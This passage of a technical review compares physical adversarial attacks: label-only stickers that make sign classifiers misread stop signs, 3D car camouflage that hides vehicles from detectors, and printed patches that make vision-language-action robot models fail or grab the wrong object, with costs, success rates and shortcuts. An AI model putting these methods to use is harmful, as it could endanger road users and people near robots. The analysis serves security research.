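| Square patch | 100,000 | 10.2% | 4 of 90 | 6.9% |

GRAPHITE needed well under half the passes. Size partly explains the gap in robustness, since the square could not grow for difficult pairs, while GRAPHITE could alter as much of the sign as it needed. But on its 84 successful pairs, GRAPHITE altered only 6.4% of the image, slightly less than the square, so choosing the shape and position clearly helped.

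Having only labels roughly doubled the altered area, from 8.8% to 16.6%, for about the same robustness. The extra computation was smaller than the query count suggests. A query needs only a forward computation, so 126,000 queries amount to about 63,000 passes, half as many again as the white-box attack. (The white-box figures cover 90 pairs rather than 1,806.)

Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), researchers at the European Commission, later rebuilt the white-box version in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They got 75.4% with the original transformations, close to the published 77.5%, but only 55.0% with a different set. Their printed patches still worked fairly well when the lighting changed, but a small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked. They did not test the label-only version, which could overfit in the same way because it also scores stickers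 on a chosen set of transformations.

### Stickers on a real stop sign

For the physical test, Feng and colleagues printed label-only attacks, which had taken about 131,000 queries each, as stickers and put them on a full-size stop sign. They photographed the sign from 14 positions, five times each, outdoors and in a room with the lights on and off. They used a detector to do most of the cropping.

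| Target | Simulation | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 201 of 210 |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 198 of 210 |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 78 of 210 |

The reported total of 420 field images covers only the first two attacks, and the third appears in an appendix. The first two did better in the photographs than in simulation, probably because the photographs were easier. Eleven of the 14 positions were within 15° of head-on, while the simulation drew angles evenly from -50° to 50°. In video from an approaching car, these two attacks worked in 97.5% and 82.1% of the sampled frames.

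The third attack relied on a patch of pure blue. Feng and colleagues simulated lighting by raising each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a random power. Pure blue consists of two zeros and a one, which stay the same at any power, so the simulation never varied the colour that the attack depended on, and more queries would not have changed that. The printer also reproduced blue badly. Darkening the outdoor photographs in software raised the success rate from 0% to 52.9%.

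### Have newer attacks lowered the query cost?

Recent papers report attacks that need far fewer queries, but none does quite what GRAPHITE does. The closest is the attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, which projects an infrared pattern, visible to cameras but not to people, onto a sign. The attacker changes some squares of the pattern at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. In digital tests on German signs in dim light, targeted attacks averaged between 28 and 376 queries, depending on the signs involved, and succeeded 76% to 99.9% of the time.

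Those attacks did not have to survive transformations. For the physical tests, the researchers added EOT and allowed 2,500 queries. The model classified stop signs as speed limits in 84.5% of frames from a car moving at 30 km/h. The query limit is nominally a fiftieth of GRAPHITE's, but it is unclear whether each transformation counts as a query. Generating one pattern takes about four minutes, or roughly 0.1 seconds per query if it uses the full budget, which would be enough time to run the model several times per query. The attacker also sees the model's probabilities, which change smoothly even under a single transformation, and can alter much more of the sign.

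MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, also use a model's scores. Adding EOT raised the median number of queries surprisingly little, from 1,079 to 1,582 on one detector and from 177 to 249 on another. The counts fit rounds of 22 queries without EOT and 31 with it, plus one query at the start, so the attack probably tests a few transformed views once per round instead of testing every candidate under all of them. Another table in the paper gives 49 and 8 "queries" for the same attacks without EOT, which would make sense if it counts rounds. The paper measures success on the untransformed image, so we don't know how the additional queries affected robustness. Its print test consists of four photographs.

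Most progress on attacks that use only labels has been on digital images. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports savings of nearly 70% when queries are scarce, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, aim to use fewer than 100 queries. Their method still searches for the direction with the shortest distance to a wrong label, as OPT does, so simply adding an 80% rule might fail for the same reasons. Even for digital attacks, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call the number of queries prohibitive.

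Many attackers would avoid querying the target by optimising on a model of their own. In digital tests, the infrared patterns caused errors over 95% of the time on the sign classifiers they were made for, and 56% to 77% of the time on other sign classifiers. Ma and colleagues tested their generated signs outdoors in sun, cloud and darkness, and the signs worked 83.3% of the time overall. They also tested the signs on six types of detector to see how well the errors carried over.

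## Painted vehicles: when rendering each view is the main expense

A road sign is flat, so Feng and colleagues could simulate a new view by tilting, shrinking or darkening one picture of it. This doesn't work for a car, because rotating a photograph of the bonnet doesn't show the doors. As a camera moves round a car, panels go out of view, curved surfaces stretch the pattern and reflections move across the paint. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* criticises attacks that alter a picture only after rendering it, because such changes do not fully account for the object's shape and how it interacts with light.

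An attacker who wants to hide a car from a detector at any angle has to paint the whole body and render it from all sides, at several distances and in varied scenes. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests each camouflage in six kinds of weather, at four distances, from ten camera heights and 18 directions, which takes 4,320 images.

These images come from CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. CARLA renders convincing shadows, glass and metallic paint, but it outputs only the image, not the gradient of each pixel with respect to the paint.

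### Getting a gradient for the paint

In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) leave the simulator unchanged and train a substitute network to imitate both the simulator and the detector. Given a pattern, the substitute predicts how strongly the detector will respond to a car painted with it. The attack alternates between training the substitute on simulator results and using its gradients to improve the pattern. Each training view requires a full rendering and a forward pass through the detector. The images lose no realism, but the quality of the gradients depends on how well the substitute imitates the simulator and detector.

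*FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack; Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses a renderer that supplies gradients. It starts with 12,500 simulator images of an ordinary car. For each image, a network finds the car's outline, the renderer draws the painted car in the same pose, and software pastes it in place of the original. The YOLOv3 detector then processes the result. Five passes through the images produce 62,500 painted views. Because the renderer draws the car separately from its surroundings, the car lacks realistic shadows and reflections.

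Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, or Differentiable Transformation Attack, train a network to imitate the simulator's rendering. It takes a simulator picture of a car in a plain reference colour and predicts how the same car would look with a different texture. The network converts the reference picture into four sets of numbers per pixel, S, A₁, M and A₂, and applies them to the new texture η:

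rendered colour = (η − S + A₁) × M + A₂

For example, M darkens the texture where the car is in shadow, and A₂ restores the windows and tyres. For a fixed view this is a linear map, like the turtle's, but it includes lighting effects that the network learned from Unreal. It cannot show one painted panel reflected in another, because each output pixel depends only on the texture at that pixel.

The researchers placed a car at 75 locations and rendered it from eight directions in 50 colours, which gave 30,000 images for training and validating the network. The attack itself uses 2,000 reference images. DTA's weak point is that it projects the pattern as if the car were mostly flat. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) correct this in *ACTIVE* by projecting the pattern from three directions, according to the position and slope of each part of the surface. They also found that nine training colours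 worked about as well as 50.

| Attack | Prepared in advance | Computed for each view | Main loss of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMOU | Simulator scenes | Simulator rendering, detector, substitute training | Gradient from an imitation |
| FCA | 12,500 simulator images | Mesh rendering, detector | Shadows and reflections |
| DTA | 30,000 images for the network, 2,000 for the attack | Rendering network, detector | Pattern misplaced on curved panels |
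| ACTIVE | 50,625 images for the network, 15,000 for the attack | Rendering network, detector | Errors in the learned rendering |

### Building the scene from photographs

The newest attacks use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour. Software adjusts these properties by gradient descent until its renderings match photographs of the object.

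To draw a new view, the renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the image and blends them from front to back. Suppose an ellipsoid with an opacity of 0.6 covers one with an opacity of 0.9. The front one supplies 60% of the pixel's colour, the rear one supplies 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, and whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining 4%. The same weights carry the detector's gradient back to the ellipsoids' colours. The attacker can therefore get views and gradients of a real object without building a 3D model by hand.

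*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach in an attack called PGA. PGA needs 200 to 300 images of the object, which can come from a single video.

An ellipsoid's colour can normally vary with the viewing direction, which helps it reproduce reflections. But during an attack, the optimiser can give the same door different colours from different sides, which ordinary paint cannot do. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) exploits this in a digital scene, with a car that looks like road from above. The YOLOv8 detector missed the car in 78 of 80 overhead views. PGA changes only the part of each colour that is the same from every direction, and it prevents ellipsoids from hiding one another as the camera moves.

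PGA also adds faint noise to the background to make the car easier to detect, then improves the camouflage against that harder background. Lou and colleagues use ten iterations for the noise and 20 for the camouflage. The car's appearance does not change during the noise iterations, so they could all reuse one rendering, though the detector must still run for each.

PGA's paint keeps the lighting of the original photographs. R-PGA separates paint from lighting by giving each ellipsoid a base colour, a roughness, a metallic value and a surface direction, then calculating how it would look in new light. When the researchers tried this on a whole outdoor scene, the reconstruction collapsed because the edges of the scene appeared in too few photographs. R-PGA therefore reconstructs only the car and relights the background with an image-translation model trained on CARLA scenes. Each view requires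 a lighting calculation, a run of the translation model and a detector pass. The attack takes 20,000 steps of eight views each, or 160,000 views in total.

R-PGA also favours difficult views. MaxOT spends extra passes searching for harmful rotations, but R-PGA keeps a difficulty score s for each combination of direction, height, distance and lighting. After each use of a combination, it updates the score with the latest loss L:

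s ← 0.5s + 0.5L

It then draws combinations with probabilities proportional to eˢ. This needs no extra renderings, since the attack has already computed L. All scores start at 10, so the attack tries every combination several times before the scores reflect difficulty. After that, it only mildly favors harder combinations. If L is the detector's confidence in one view, it lies between 0 and 1, so the hardest combination is at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the easiest.

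Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling follows the gradient of a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. This holds exactly only if the stored scores equal the current losses, but the scores are running averages from earlier versions of the paint.

Some attackers avoid 3D. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) repaints cars in real photographs with an image-editing model, so the scene is as realistic as possible. But an edited photograph shows only one view, so it doesn't determine the paint on the far side of the car.

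### A faster renderer or fewer views

FCA, PGA and R-PGA all ran on RTX 3090 graphics cards (one for PGA and four for R-PGA), but their published settings don't include running times. The DTA paper and the main text of ACTIVE give neither hardware nor running times. The times below are therefore assumptions, with 40 milliseconds for each detector pass and eight views per step.

| Rendering time per view | Time per step | With a renderer four times as fast | With four views |
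|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 1.60 s | 0.64 s | 0.80 s |
| 40 ms | 0.64 s | 0.40 s | 0.32 s |
| 10 ms | 0.40 s | 0.34 s | 0.20 s |

Halving the number of views halves the time per step in every row, because it cuts both rendering and detection time. The faster renderer saves more time than that only when rendering takes over twice as long as detection. In the last row, even an instant renderer would save a fifth of the time.

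Using fewer views makes the gradient noisier, so the attacker may need more steps and lose the saving. The table does not include this effect. A faster renderer does not add this noise if its images are equally good.

A learned renderer also takes a lot of preparation. Suppose a simulator image takes 160 milliseconds and a pass through the rendering network takes 20. These would be the times for ACTIVE:

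| Task | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Render simulator images | 65,625 images | 2.9 hours |
| Train the network for 20 rounds | 1,012,500 passes | 5.6 hours |
| Render painted views for the attack | 450,000 passes | 2.5 hours |

The total is 11 hours, plus five for the detector. Rendering all 450,000 views in the simulator would take 20 hours and provide no gradients. On these figures, the preparation saves more time than it takes after about 220,000 views. A second camouflage for the same cars, perhaps against another detector, would need only the last 2.5 hours of rendering.

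An attacker using DTA could save more time by computing the four sets of numbers once for each of the 2,000 reference images and storing them, since they do not depend on the new texture. The published algorithm reruns the network every time, for a total of 400,000 runs over 200 rounds. Storing the numbers at full precision would take about 25 GB, but rendering a view would then need only a few operations per pixel. The detector would take up nearly all the remaining time, so only fewer views or a faster detector could speed up the attack much further.

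### Results on model cars

Most of these papers measure average precision (AP), which combines the share of cars a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box's overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. FCA uses a simpler measure, the percentage of correct detections. On either measure, a lower figure means a stronger attack, but an AP of 30% does not mean that the detector found the car in 30% of photographs.

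| Attack | Physical model | Detector | Ordinary car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Toy car | YOLOv5 | 100% | 65.3% |
| FCA | Toy car | Mask R-CNN | 96.5% | 29.2% |
| DTA | 1:10 scale | EfficientDet-D0 (attacked) | 94% | 34% |
| DTA | 1:10 scale | YOLOv4 | 96% | 61% |
| ACTIVE | 1:10 scale | YOLOv3 (attacked) | 90.8% | 8.8% |
| ACTIVE | 1:10 scale | YOLOv7 | 95.0% | 48.8% |
| R-PGA | 1:24 scale | YOLOv3 (attacked) | 91.3% | 28.4% |

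The FCA test used 144 photographs, taken from eight directions at three distances in three settings. The DTA test covered each car from eight directions in ten places, at similar distances and heights. R-PGA had the largest test, with about 1,200 photographs per attack at three light levels. Its cameras were 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car.

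None of these tests used a full-size painted vehicle. A scale model can reproduce the angles and apparent size of a real car, but printed stickers may not reflect light the way car paint does.

The DTA and ACTIVE tests also lack a useful control, a model car with a random pattern. In DTA's simulator tests, a random mosaic lowered EfficientDet's AP from 98% to 62%, and DTA lowered it to 34%. More than half of DTA's drop therefore came from covering the car in an unusual pattern. In the same test, CAMOU lowered AP to 53%. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), whose method searches for mosaic patterns without gradients or a substitute network, lowered it to 46%.

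In ACTIVE's simulator tests, YOLOv3's AP was 59.2% with CAMOU, barely below the 60.3% with a simple, unoptimised camouflage pattern. It was 33.3% with DTA and 19.5% with ACTIVE. Suryanto and colleagues rebuilt CAMOU for these comparisons, so the original might have done better in its own setting, but access to gradients clearly made a large difference here.

R-PGA's lead is smaller in the physical test than in simulation. Lou and colleagues say that it beat its best competitor by 6.1 points on the model car, but they compare it with RAUCA-E2E, at 34.5%. ACTIVE did better than that, at 32.8%, so the lead was 4.4 points. In simulation, R-PGA reached 2.3% on the same detector and ACTIVE 19.3%, a gap of 17 points. (A second table in the paper gives ACTIVE 34.6%, apparently because several figures ended up under the wrong headings.)

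ACTIVE's result also varied between laboratories, from 8.8% on its creators' model to 32.8% on R-PGA's. That 24-point difference is much larger than the gap between the two attacks, so figures from different papers can't establish which attack is best.

### Did realism or extra views help more?

The clearest evidence for realism comes from a test in the ACTIVE paper. Suryanto and colleagues took camouflages optimised with different renderers and applied them fully to the same car in Unreal. These are the APs for YOLOv3, which detected the ordinary car with an AP of 99.6%:

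| Attack | In its own renderer | In Unreal |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| DTA | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| ACTIVE | 1.3% | 7.3% |

FCA lost nearly all its effect, although its original version used 12,500 images from many angles and distances. DTA's original version used only 2,000, all from one distance and height. More views evidently did not make up for a poor simulation of the paint.

The test favours DTA and ACTIVE, however, because their networks were trained to imitate Unreal. Suryanto and colleagues attribute FCA's failure partly to reflections on metallic paint, which hid the pattern. Printed stickers on a toy car probably reflect less, which may be why FCA worked better on the toy than in Unreal. Rendering therefore needs to be realistic for the particular object, including its finish.

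Variety mattered more in ACTIVE's ablation. The basic version had an AP of 60.1%. Placing the pattern more accurately on the car lowered this to 43.7%, randomly shifting, rescaling and changing the brightness and contrast of the finished pictures lowered it to 38.9%, and doing both lowered it to 22.5%. The random changes require no new renderings, so they add little computation to full 3D views, though they can't replace them. PGA gained much less from such changes, going from 5.5% to 3.6% on the detector it attacked, but it had little room left to improve.

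R-PGA's ablation compares realism with the choice of views. Under the complete attack, six detectors had an average AP of 6.8% in simulation. The average rose to 12.6% without adjustable lighting, 10.7% without the relit backgrounds, and 9.7% without the preference for difficult views. The two realism components, lighting and backgrounds, therefore each helped more than the choice of views, though by only a few points. The ablation did not vary the number of views.

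Further optimisation on difficult views can also achieve very little. Wang and colleagues collected 4,932 images in which FCA had failed and optimised the paint further on them. The success rate rose from 87.7% to 90.1% at best against YOLOv5, but fell slightly against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. A possible reason is that gradients from different angles conflict, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*. A change that hides the front of the car may therefore make the side easier to detect. Their attack, GRAC, reweights the gradients to reduce this conflict.

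Other improvements were made together, so their effects cannot be separated. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), which introduced RAUCA-E2E, replaced 128 fixed viewpoints with a broader range, added more weather conditions, and matched the simulated paint to the material used in the physical test.

R-PGA's model car provides the only physical comparison under controlled changes of light. These are the APs for YOLOv3, averaged over viewing angles and distances:

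| Attack | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCAC | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% |
| GRAC | 61.4% | 45.0% | 81.6% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% |
| ACTIVE | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| R-PGA | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% |

GCAC, a 2025 attack that adjusts conflicting gradients from different views, matched ACTIVE in normal light but failed badly in low light. GRAC models the light but still did worst overall among these five. ACTIVE's results varied slightly less with the light than R-PGA's, although ACTIVE handles much of this variation by randomly changing brightness and contrast.

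Once an attack covers every side of the car, rendering the paint accurately and varying the light seem more useful than adding more similar views. The evidence is mostly from simulation. To settle the question physically, researchers would need to print camouflages made with the same renderer but different numbers of views, and others made with the same views but different renderers, then photograph them all on the same car.

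## Printed patches against robot control models: when each model pass is expensive

For painted vehicles, rendering can take more time than running the detector, but with the large models that now control some robots, running the model takes most of the time. A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs the robot's next movement. It repeats this until the task is finished, up to 520 times in the longest tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that most of the studies below use.

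The usual target is OpenVLA, which has about seven billion parameters. As Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a vision encoder extracts features from the image, and a projector converts them into tokens for a language model. The language model combines these tokens with the instruction, and an action head outputs seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

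A 224-pixel-wide image becomes 256 tokens. By the common estimate of two operations per parameter per token, the forward half of a pass takes about 3.6 trillion operations, a few hundred times as many as Inception v3 needs. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill about 14 GB of memory, which leaves less room to run many inputs in parallel. Lu and colleagues process two images at a time. Each transformation the attacker samples adds another pass of this size.

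*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first patch attacks on these models. The best-known version of the attack, UADA, pushes each predicted movement towards the extreme farthest from the correct movement. It draws one random rotation and shear per update and makes 50 updates on each batch of frames, so each frame appears under 50 transformations but needs only one model pass per update.

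### Averaging over frames, tasks and instructions

A patch on a robot's table has to keep working while the arm moves and objects change position. It may also have to work for several tasks and for different wordings of the same instruction. The attacker then minimises a mean over all of these:

𝔼[A(t(xₛ, p), l)]

Here xₛ is a camera frame, l is an instruction, p is the patch and t is a transformation that places the patch in the frame.

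Running every combination of ten frames, ten instructions and ten transformations would take 1,000 passes per update. Drawing one random combination for each pass avoids this, and it is also the most accurate way to spend a fixed number of passes. Suppose the attacker uses B frames with K transformations of each. If Vₛ is the variance of the gradient between frames, and Vₜ the variance between transformations of the same frame, the mean squared error is

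Vₛ/B + Vₜ/(BK).

With 40 model passes, transforming 40 frames once each gives an error of (Vₛ + Vₜ)/40. Transforming four frames ten times each gives Vₛ/4 + Vₜ/40, which is never smaller, so repeating a frame makes sense only when the attacker has few frames.

How much the extra averaging matters depends on the model. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks robot models that generate intermediate reasoning before they act, and steers them towards the wrong object. It optimises each patch on 25 arrangements of the objects, but with only one wording of each instruction. The patches worked almost as well on ten new arrangements (51.6%) as on the original ones (52.5%). Rewording the instruction cut the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, but only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct.

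Recorded frames usually show a robot working normally, but a successful patch sends the robot off course, where its camera captures frames that the attacker never used. TRACO, the attack in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), therefore updates its target movements for the positions that the robot reaches under the current patch. With printed patches, the robot picked up the attacker's chosen object in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a simpler attack. If the two attacks were equally effective, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in four.

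### A patch made from the start of one task

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume that the attacker sees only the first F frames of a task. (They call this number K.) The attacker first finds the 42-by-42-pixel square that receives the most attention from the model in the last of these frames, then optimises a patch there to minimise

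−Σₜ Σₙ d²ₙ,ₜ − 12 Σₜ cos(mₜ, u),

where t now numbers the frames. In the first term, dₙ,ₜ is how far the patch shifts the model's attention for noun n, such as "bottle", across the image. In the second, mₜ is the predicted direction of movement and u is the direction that would bend the arm's path most sharply, chosen from 100 random candidates.

The loss adds up the results for several frames of one task with one instruction. It samples no physical transformations, so there is no evidence here on whether they help. Using more frames did help at first. Averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, the robot failed 58.7% of the time with 10 frames, 72.7% with 20, 81.0% with 30 and 80.7% with 40. (In the UADA tests, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of these tasks with no patch at all.)

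With 30 frames, 50 updates took 47 to 53 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics card. Optimising over the full length of the task took 351 to 783 seconds. The four groups of tasks have maximum lengths of 220, 280, 300 and 520 frames. If each update processes every frame once, all eight reported times work out to 30 to 35 milliseconds per frame. The speed-up of 7 to 17 times therefore seems to come almost entirely from using fewer frames. Averaging over 40 transformations of each frame would increase a 50-second run to about 33 minutes.

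### The printed patch

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed the patch at 18 by 18 centimetres and mounted it on a rigid support in the workspace of a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B. The patch roughly faced an overhead camera. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without.

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% |
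| Move the tiger from the red bowl to the grey bowl | 58% | 8% |

These drops are far too large to be chance, but the test did not include an unoptimised patch covering the same area, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the pattern and how much from putting a conspicuous square in view.

The test was also much narrower than driving past a sign. The camera and the front-facing patch were both fixed, so the patch kept almost the same size, angle and position in the image throughout. The main things that varied were the lighting, the printed colours and the moving arm. When a car approaches a sign from 250 feet to 25 feet, the sign becomes ten times wider in the image, and the viewing angle changes as well. Yuan and Zhang's tests showed that a patch needs EOT mainly to work from other views, and this robot's camera had practically only one. The result is good evidence that a patch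 can work in that position without sampled transformations, but it could easily fail if the camera were on a moving robot.

Other printed tests don't show how much the transformations add, because none compared patches optimised with and without them. UADA, which samples rotation and shear, succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials in front of a fixed webcam. Huang and colleagues used EOT, corrected for perspective and trained a small network to predict how printing and photography would change the colours. Their robot picked up a knife instead of a carrot in 5 of 15 trials with a bare patch, and in 19 of 50 with objects standing on the patch. Causing this specific error is harder than making the robot fail, so the lower success rates don't mean that the patches were weaker.

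A test could also vary the view more. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps its pattern around a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres and, for each trial, puts the ball in a random spot visible to at least two cameras.

### DURA: one target movement across many scenes

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, introduce DURA, which tries to make the robot perform one chosen movement, such as standing still, whenever the patch is in view. It minimises

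(1/B) Σ_b Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(y_b,ᵢ(p), aᵢ\*),

where y_b,ᵢ is part i of the model's output for frame b and aᵢ\* is the target for that part. The weights w are 1.0 for changes in position, 0.5 for rotation and 0.2 for the gripper. Each of the B frames comes with its own instruction and its own position and pose for the patch. The loss therefore averages over frames, tasks and placements, with one placement per frame.

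DURA adds noise to an ordinary picture and uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove the noise in small steps, rather than changing pixels directly. After each step, it adjusts the result to lower the attack loss. The finished patch still looks like a picture of something.

An attacker without gradients can estimate the adjustment from random changes, much as GRAPHITE does when boosting. The default is 2,048 queries per update for 100 updates, or 204,800 in total. It is unclear from the description whether each query runs the model once or tests a candidate on a batch of 16 frames, the batch size in the timing experiments. If each query uses a batch, the model runs nearly 3.3 million times.

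These are OpenVLA's failure rates on LIBERO:

| Patch | Made on a model trained in simulation | Made on a model trained on real robot data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Pixel search with queries | 42.3% | 39.3% |
| DURA with queries | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| DURA with gradients | 100% | 100% |

All the trials took place in a simulator, although Han and colleagues label the last column "physical", as Lu and colleagues and the UADA paper do for similar tests. The pixel search used as many queries as DURA and did hardly any better than an ordinary picture. Restricting the search to images a diffusion model can generate evidently mattered much more than the number of queries. More queries still helped DURA, whose success rate in a separate test rose from 49% with 128 queries per update to 100% with 2,048.

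The paper does not test DURA without varied placements, so how much they contribute is unknown. In the physical demonstration, a robot arm watched by one fixed camera was putting bread into a basket. It stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the patch was removed, and stopped again when the patch returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stopping, but Han and colleagues do not report the number of trials or a success rate.

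### OAPA: a patch under the object

The attack in Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, is called OAPA. It lays a 25-centimetre square under the object that the robot has to move. The attacker optimises it on FastWAM, a "world action model", a type of robot model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. The goal is to maximise

𝔼[D(H_p, H_c)].

H_p and H_c are the internal features FastWAM computes just before it outputs movements, H_p with the patch and H_c without it. D is either one minus their cosine similarity or the size of their difference relative to H_c. The loss does not target a particular wrong movement, so the attacker can use it for tasks that need very different movements.

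Each update uses one recorded state from each of ten tasks, each with a random rotation, brightness and contrast. Software draws the patch in perspective for two cameras, one on the robot's wrist, and hides any part of the patch that is behind other objects. The wrist camera also varies the viewpoint somewhat, because the arm is in a different position in each state. Over 8,000 updates, the attack makes 80,000 passes with the patch and 80,000 forward passes without it.

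Liu and colleagues did not test the attack without the random changes. They did include a random patch as a control, and tested the finished patch on four models that they had not used to optimise it. These are task success rates in 400 simulated trials per figure, with the cosine version of the loss:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | OAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
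| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π₀ | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

More than half the damage to FastWAM came from having any patch there. On its longest tasks, the random patch cut success from 93% to 42%, so the 18-centimetre printed patch needed a control. Measured against the random patch, OAPA did more harm to each of the other four models than to the one it was optimised on. All five models performed the same benchmark tasks, which probably made transfer easier.

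The patch was much more effective under the object. On FastWAM, the robot's task success rate was 32.5% with the patch there and 73% to 86% with it elsewhere on the table. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patch's link with the object, but they had optimised the patch only for that kind of position, and one optimised for the centre of the table might have done better there. Being under an object does still seem to matter, because when they moved the finished patch under a second object, robots completed only 7 of 300 tasks, and in 90% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

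They also printed two versions of the patch and report that both disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no success rates.

### What the attacks cost

| Attack | Inputs per update | Transformations per input | Updates | Passes | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 30 frames of one task | None | 50 | 1,500 | One H100 | 47–53 s |
| DURA, with gradients | 16 frames from several tasks | 1 | Up to 200 | Up to 3,200 | One H200 | Minutes |
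| OAPA | 10 states, one per task | 1 | 8,000 | 80,000, plus 80,000 forward runs | Not given | Not given |

The pass counts are estimates from the published settings. The first two attacks need little computation mainly because they make few updates. At 33 milliseconds a pass, 3,200 passes would take just under two minutes, which is consistent with DURA's reported time. In Han and colleagues' tests, UADA and two related attacks needed hours to approach the same success rate.

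We can't compare OAPA's computing time with that of the other attacks, because Liu and colleagues don't report their hardware or running time, and FastWAM may be faster or slower than OpenVLA. Lu and colleagues don't report these either. Their attack runs for 2,000 iterations on batches of two frames, with 50 updates of the patch per batch. That is 4,000 model passes if an iteration means an update, or 200,000 if it means a batch. Huang and colleagues used one H800 card and batches of four, but don't give a running time in their main text.

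### Using part of the model, or a different one

A loss on internal features can save computation if the features come early in the model. OAPA uses features from the end, so it saves little. Lu and colleagues mainly use the output of OpenVLA's vision encoder and projector, which together have under a billion of the model's seven billion parameters. An attacker who used only this output could skip the language model and most of the computation.

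Lu and colleagues do run the language model, for two more loss terms that draw its attention to the patch and make the patch's features conflict with the instruction. These terms seem to add little. In a transfer test, the robot's success rate was 61.5% under the full attack, 62.5% without the first term and 63.5% without the second, but 85.8% without the feature loss. With 400 trials per figure, differences of one or two points could be chance. Lu and colleagues did not test the attack without both terms or measure the time this would save.

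The attack also uses a worst-case loss. Before updating the patch, it runs an eight-step search for faint image noise that weakens the attack, then optimises the patch against that noise. Dropping this search raised the success rate slightly, from 61.5% to 62.3%, so the extra steps had little measurable benefit.

Optimising on a smaller model would also reduce the computation. A model with one billion parameters would need about a seventh of OpenVLA's computation per pass if it processed the same number of tokens. None of these studies compares source models of different sizes, so it is unknown how much this would lower the attack's success rate. The attacker can also reuse one patch on many targets instead of optimising a new one for each, as OAPA does with one patch against five models.

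How well a patch transfers depends on how closely the models are related. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes patches that an attacker optimises on a public model and then uses against private models fine-tuned from it, even for tasks the attacker has never seen. It finds that the patches produce features resembling those of a robot. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) instead uses the public vision-language model from which developers made the robot model. The attacker then needs no access to any robot model, but may not save much computation, because the vision-language model can be nearly as large as the robot model.

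Lu and colleagues measured the loss from transfer on LIBERO. These are task success rates with patches made on OpenVLA, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Model tested | No patch | Patch from a simulation-trained source | Patch from a source trained on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group of tasks | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
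| π₀ | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

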